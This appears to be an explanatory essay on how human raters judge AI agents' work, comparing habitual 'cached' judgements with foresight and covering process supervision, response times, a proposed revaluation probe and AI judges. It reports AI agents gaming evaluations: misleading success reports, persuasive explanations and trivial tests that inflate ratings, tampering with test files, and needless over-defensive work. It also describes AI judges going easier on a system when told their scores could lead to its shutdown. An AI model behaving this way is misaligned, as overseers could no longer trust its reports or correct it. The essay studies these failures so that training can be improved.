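A rater who looks ahead can mark down an edit today because it will corrupt records next year. The agent then gets long-range guidance without having to wait for the outcome or plan that far ahead itself. MONA relies on this kind of approval, and its experiments support the training method, though software and AI models provided the approval instead of human raters. The delivery game supports the assumption that people look ahead when they rate, since raters gave credit for a better position before it had earned anything.

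The guidance is only as good as the rater's mental model, so a rater who underestimates the chance of corrupted records may still approve the handler. Such mistakes happen even when people try to check, as with the programmers who ran an AI system's code and approved it despite its errors. Any estimate of how much damage these mistakes do when a system trains on many such step ratings is an inference.

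### Cached values applied to results

A finished program with a catch-all error handler appears to work because it doesn't crash, the tests pass, and the agent reports success. If those signs have accompanied good programs in the past, a rater who relies on cached values will score the program highly, and the agent will learn to produce those signs.

People can attach value to a feature they know is irrelevant. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, the experimenters told participants that a symbol's colour, not its shape, determined where it led. Participants still tended to rate a shape more highly if they had won the last time they chose it.

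*When Collaboration Falters* is a little closer to rating, because people evaluated a partner as well as themselves. A model in which evaluations followed the returns from the task fitted better than one in which people compared each decision with an ideal one. But unlike most raters, the participants took part in the task themselves.

Real preference data show a similar pattern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a data set used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, people chose the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. If a reward model's scores reproduced this preference through formatting alone, lists would get a bonus of about 0.64, not far below the 0.8 by which the cached values favoured the handler. The answers with lists may also have been better in other ways,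 so we can't conclude that people were responding to the format itself, let alone to a cached value for it.

### Foresight applied to results

A foresighted rater considers what the finished program will do in use, but may have to rely on the agent's report to find out. If the report puts the chance of a harmful hidden failure at 5 per cent when it is really 30, the handler appears to be worth 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.275. The rater then prefers it to stopping with an error about 59 per cent of the time, instead of 32 per cent with an accurate report, so training would reward the misleading report.

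This prediction has the most direct experimental support of the four. In the RLHS shopping experiments, training on immediate ratings produced chatbots that satisfied simulated customers while leaving them worse off. Applying this result to code is an inference, and code reviewers, unlike the shoppers, can protect themselves by reading the program or running it.

An agent can also inflate the rater's forecast for a single step by attaching a persuasive explanation. Judging only the result gives the agent more opportunities to inflate its rating, because its earlier actions can change the evidence the rater sees at the end. Trivial tests had this effect in the MONA experiments.

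### The case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for supervising steps in "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two main reasons. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, the results arrive too late to train a system on them. And if developers don't use a measure of outcomes, an AI system can't learn to game it.

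One of its examples is an AI system that advises a business. A version trained on results learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, whereas one trained on steps imitates actions that "look good to a human supervisor in foresight", with AI tools helping the supervisor evaluate them. Training on steps requires breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. Programmers already trust their code partly because they can work out what each line does and how the parts fit together.

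The argument for supervising steps assumes that the rater reasons about them. If a reviewer instead approves edits because they look familiar, the agent still has no outcome measure to game, but the approval provides long-range guidance only to the extent that the program resembles past ones. Rating steps is therefore not enough to guarantee that guidance.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on final results can almost always improve its score on any one measure, and it expects strong pressure to train systems this way. It notes that systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

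### What human approval rules out

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a forum post, responds to a version of the idea put forward by Holden Karnofsky and now also called MONA. According to the post, this training does remove one incentive to seek power, even if the system can think however it likes between steps. But the post argues that a system trained this way is unlikely to get much done and might still develop long-term goals of its own.

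An AI system designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. This could be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the design to tell. Because the system is trying to win approval rather than finish the aeroplane, the auditor must also be able to pick the useful proposal out of thousands that look much like it. The post also predicts that the system's explanations will become more elaborate over time and gradually turn into manipulation.

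Another example is move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. It was effective for reasons that human experts couldn't follow. A system trained to win their approval for each move would probably have learned not to play it.

Suppose an AI makes a good move in a game, but human raters mark it down. A rater who relies on cached values would do so because the move looks wrong, and a foresighted rater would do so because they can't see where it leads. Software that plays out the rest of the game could change the foresighted rater's mind, but it could help the other rater only after they stopped relying on the cached value.

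AlphaGo could discover the move because every game of Go ends with a clear winner. When results are this quick and reliable, developers have less need to supervise steps. The aeroplane example is harder to answer, because designing an aeroplane is the kind of long project for which Ought recommends supervising steps. Ought would divide the design into parts that an auditor can judge separately, but it is unclear how many such projects can be divided this way.

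### What cached values can store

Cached values can also be more accurate than a short forecast. Suppose a reviewer has worked for years on programs that handle important records and has always heard about the failures that followed. Their cached value for the catch-all handler has settled near its true average of −0.85, so they choose it over stopping with an error about 32 per cent of the time. A less experienced colleague spends a minute looking one step ahead, sees only that the handler prevents a crash, values it at +0.5, and chooses it about 65 per cent of the time. The experienced reviewer may not be able to explain what would go wrong, so requiring an explicit forecast for every score could make their ratings worse.

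A longer forecast may not be feasible either, as Crockett notes. A program with ten stages, each of which can go three ways, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths. No reviewer can consider them all, but a cached value summarises the outcomes of the paths that past programs took.

Planning can also improve the cached values behind habitual judgments. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* gives the example of someone who happens to be carrying an umbrella when it pours on a summer's day. Knowing that heavy rain is rare in summer, they might raise the value they attach to carrying an umbrella in winter instead. In the experiments, participants' ratings showed this kind of updating only when they knew how the task worked. A well-informed reviewer's instant reaction may therefore draw on earlier reasoning.

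This defence depends on the conditions for trustworthy intuition that Kahneman and Klein described, especially prompt and accurate feedback. It is convincing for faults that programmers soon notice, such as a slow database query, but much less convincing for faults that stay hidden.

### Separating the rater's forecast from the reward

Developers could keep the ratings as they are and change what the learner assumes about them. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argued that models of raters were too simple and should allow for differences between people and between situations, and for changes over time. It also warned that more realistic models would probably make learning harder.

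Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped-return method keeps the rater's forecast separate from the reward. If a chess player prefers sequences in which the opponent loses a queen, the learner can infer that the player values winning rather than capturing queens for its own sake.

The method adds no new task for raters, but it can't remove a cached value attached to the action itself, and the evidence for it so far comes from proofs and simulations.

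### Asking raters what they expect to happen

In experiments on moral dilemmas, Maier and colleagues measured people's expectations about outcomes separately from their feelings about acts. Code reviewers could likewise estimate the chance that a change will corrupt records and say how bad that would be. If a reviewer puts the chance at 10 per cent and the developer knows it is 30 per cent, the developer can correct the forecast and keep the reviewer's judgement of the harm.

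Full explanations take a lot of time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average to judge each item. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took another 275 to 308 seconds, making the whole process about six times as long. Giving a single probability would take much less time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators didn't notice when experimenters had swapped their preferences, so an explanation given after a choice may not describe how the person made it. The paper suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they commit to an answer, which may be better than asking afterwards. This might encourage them to look ahead, but it could also make them ignore sound experience they can't put into words.

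### Recording response times

Response times cost almost nothing to record. Researchers have used them to estimate how strongly people prefer one option to another, since people tend to choose faster when the preference is strong. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. In a simple version,

mean decision time = tanh(gap / 2) / (gap / 2)

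where the gap is the difference between the two scores in the logistic rule, and an evenly balanced choice takes one unit of time. The function tanh levels off at 1, so for large gaps, doubling the gap roughly halves the time. Raters with gaps of 4 and 8 would choose the better option 98.2 and 99.97 per cent of the time, and it could take hundreds of choices to tell them apart. Their mean times would be 0.48 and 0.25, which is a much clearer difference.

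*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that using response times reduced errors in identifying people's preferences, in simulations based on three real data sets. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to more complex reward models and tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proved that response times can reveal the average preference of a group whose members disagree, even if each person makes only one choice. The paper's test on real data used choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later.

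Results with real ratings of AI answers are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a data set in which four people compared each pair of answers. Response times were not a useful sign of how strong a preference was, perhaps because the raters also had to write justifications and fill in other details. Agreement among the four raters worked better, and using it raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

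A rater's speed doesn't show whether they used a cached value either. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) had 25 people choose how to divide money with someone else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly people preferred the option they chose, so the faster times aren't good evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

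Using response times could even make the problem worse, although this is an inference from the formula. Suppose raters choose the handler 69 per cent of the time but take half as long as the model predicts because they are retrieving a cached value. Sawarni and colleagues' basic formula divides the average choice by the average time, so halving the time would double the estimated gap from 0.8 to 1.6. The reward model would then learn a stronger preference for the handler than the raters' choices support.

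### More time and more expertise

Giving raters two minutes per review instead of one roughly doubles the labour cost, and they may not use the extra minute to look ahead. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) gave 391 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and found only a weak correlation between time taken and accuracy. They didn't test the effect of allowing people more time. Experiments on time pressure suggest that extra time should help most when the old limit was too short to think the case through.

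Experts are more expensive, but in counselling, for example, they noticed problems that most lay raters missed. Developers could save money by sending experts only the items on which lay raters disagree. But experts would then not see the catch-all handler if the lay raters all liked it, so it might be better to choose items by what is at stake and have an expert review any change that affects important records. Neither method has been shown to correct cached judgements.

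Dropping inconsistent raters is cheaper, but it can change the data considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that doing so reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Filtering for consistency also wouldn't remove raters who rely on cached values, because someone who retrieves the same value every time is consistent.

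### Checking results automatically

Software can check many results with little effort once someone has written the tests, but it checks only what the tests cover. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that worked in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not they had made the right business decision. The software rejected badly formed requests but didn't flag poor choices. Similarly, tests would pass the catch-all handler unless one of them simulated a database failure and checked what happened to the records. Agents can also tamper with the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes agents that edited the test files before its developers added safeguards.

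A check on results also can't correct behaviour that leaves the result unchanged. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) found that agents doing too much defensive work, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code, succeeded as often as the rest. A common training method uses only the differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so it can't favour one attempt over another if they all earn the same reward. The researchers therefore added a check for excessive defensive work to the reward. Human ratings could supply similar information, since the developers in *ParanoiaEval* clearly disliked such work.

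### A revaluation probe

None of these remedies shows which way of judging a rater used. Researchers could get better evidence from a revaluation probe, in which they tell raters that an action's consequences have changed and check whether the ratings change too.

In the code example, raters would first compare two changes, adding the handler and stopping, in a program where hidden failures are harmless. Half would then read a notice that the program now sends its output to another system, which corrupts important records if it receives a false 0. The rest would read an irrelevant notice of the same length. Everyone would then compare the two changes again. The table shows how often raters who read the relevant notice should choose the handler, given the same values as before.

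| The rater relies on | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 69% | 69% |
| Foresight | 65% | 32% |
| A mixture, with a weight of 0.39 on foresight | 67% | 55% |

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two groups after the notice, researchers would need about 33 independent judgements per group if raters relied on foresight and about 240 if they used the mixture. The group with the irrelevant notice is necessary because ratings change even without a relevant notice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9 per cent of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 58.6 per cent if they had called it slightly better.

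The notice should report a change in what the handler leads to, not only in how bad a known outcome is. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that people might store predictions about which situations usually follow an action, called a successor representation. A reviewer who remembers that handlers produce false zeros could lower their rating on hearing that false zeros have become more harmful, without thinking through the program. But that memory is out of date if the false zero now leads to a different result.

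Psychologists have run this kind of test on people's own preferences. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which 58 people rated starting points before and after a change. A score of 0 meant that their preference stayed the same, and 1 meant that it reversed completely. The average was 0.52 when the rewards changed and 0.45 when the paths to them changed, so people adjusted only partly in both cases. The participants experienced the changes themselves, whereas raters would read about them. No published study appears to have tried this test on people rating AI output.

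As in devaluation tests, an unchanged judgement wouldn't prove that the rater relied on a cached value, and a rater who changed their judgement might have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The experimenters could make guessing harder by splitting the news into two notices, one saying that the program supplies the billing system and the other that the billing system treats 0 as "paid". Neither would mention error handlers, so raters would have to work out the connection themselves.

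### AI raters trained on human judgements

AI raters can inherit human raters' cached judgements at several stages. A reward model learns them directly from those raters' verdicts. A language model trained with that reward model may carry them over when developers use it as a judge, and any later model trained on the judge's labels may learn them too.

Some biases are stronger in reward models than in the human feedback used to train them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one superficial feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The AI judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across all the features, the models' choices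 differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. Training reward models on extra pairs in which the superficially attractive answer was labelled the worse one cut this to 32.5 per cent, and these pairs needed no new human ratings.

Developers may not notice when a reward model has learned from unstable labels. *Aligning to Illusions* found that the standard measures of reward model quality showed no visible change when this happened.

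AI raters don't inherit every bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tracked two families of small language models through preference training. The models began to write more predictable stories, but when they judged stories by others, their preference for predictable ones grew by less than one percentage point on the best estimate, and by about five at most. Training did make them more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. Larger, current models may behave differently. A judge that can run a program also doesn't have to score it by how the code looks.

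The revaluation probe would be easy to run on AI raters, because they can judge both versions of a case without remembering the first. *Context Over Content* (2026) ran a similar test. It gave AI judges the same material each time but added a sentence about what their scores would lead to, such as the retraining or shutdown of the system they were judging. It predicted that judges would be stricter if high scores would release the system to millions of users, but they were more lenient. To test for foresight, the added sentence would have to describe the consequences of the action under review, such as what the handler would now do to the records, rather than the consequences of the verdict.
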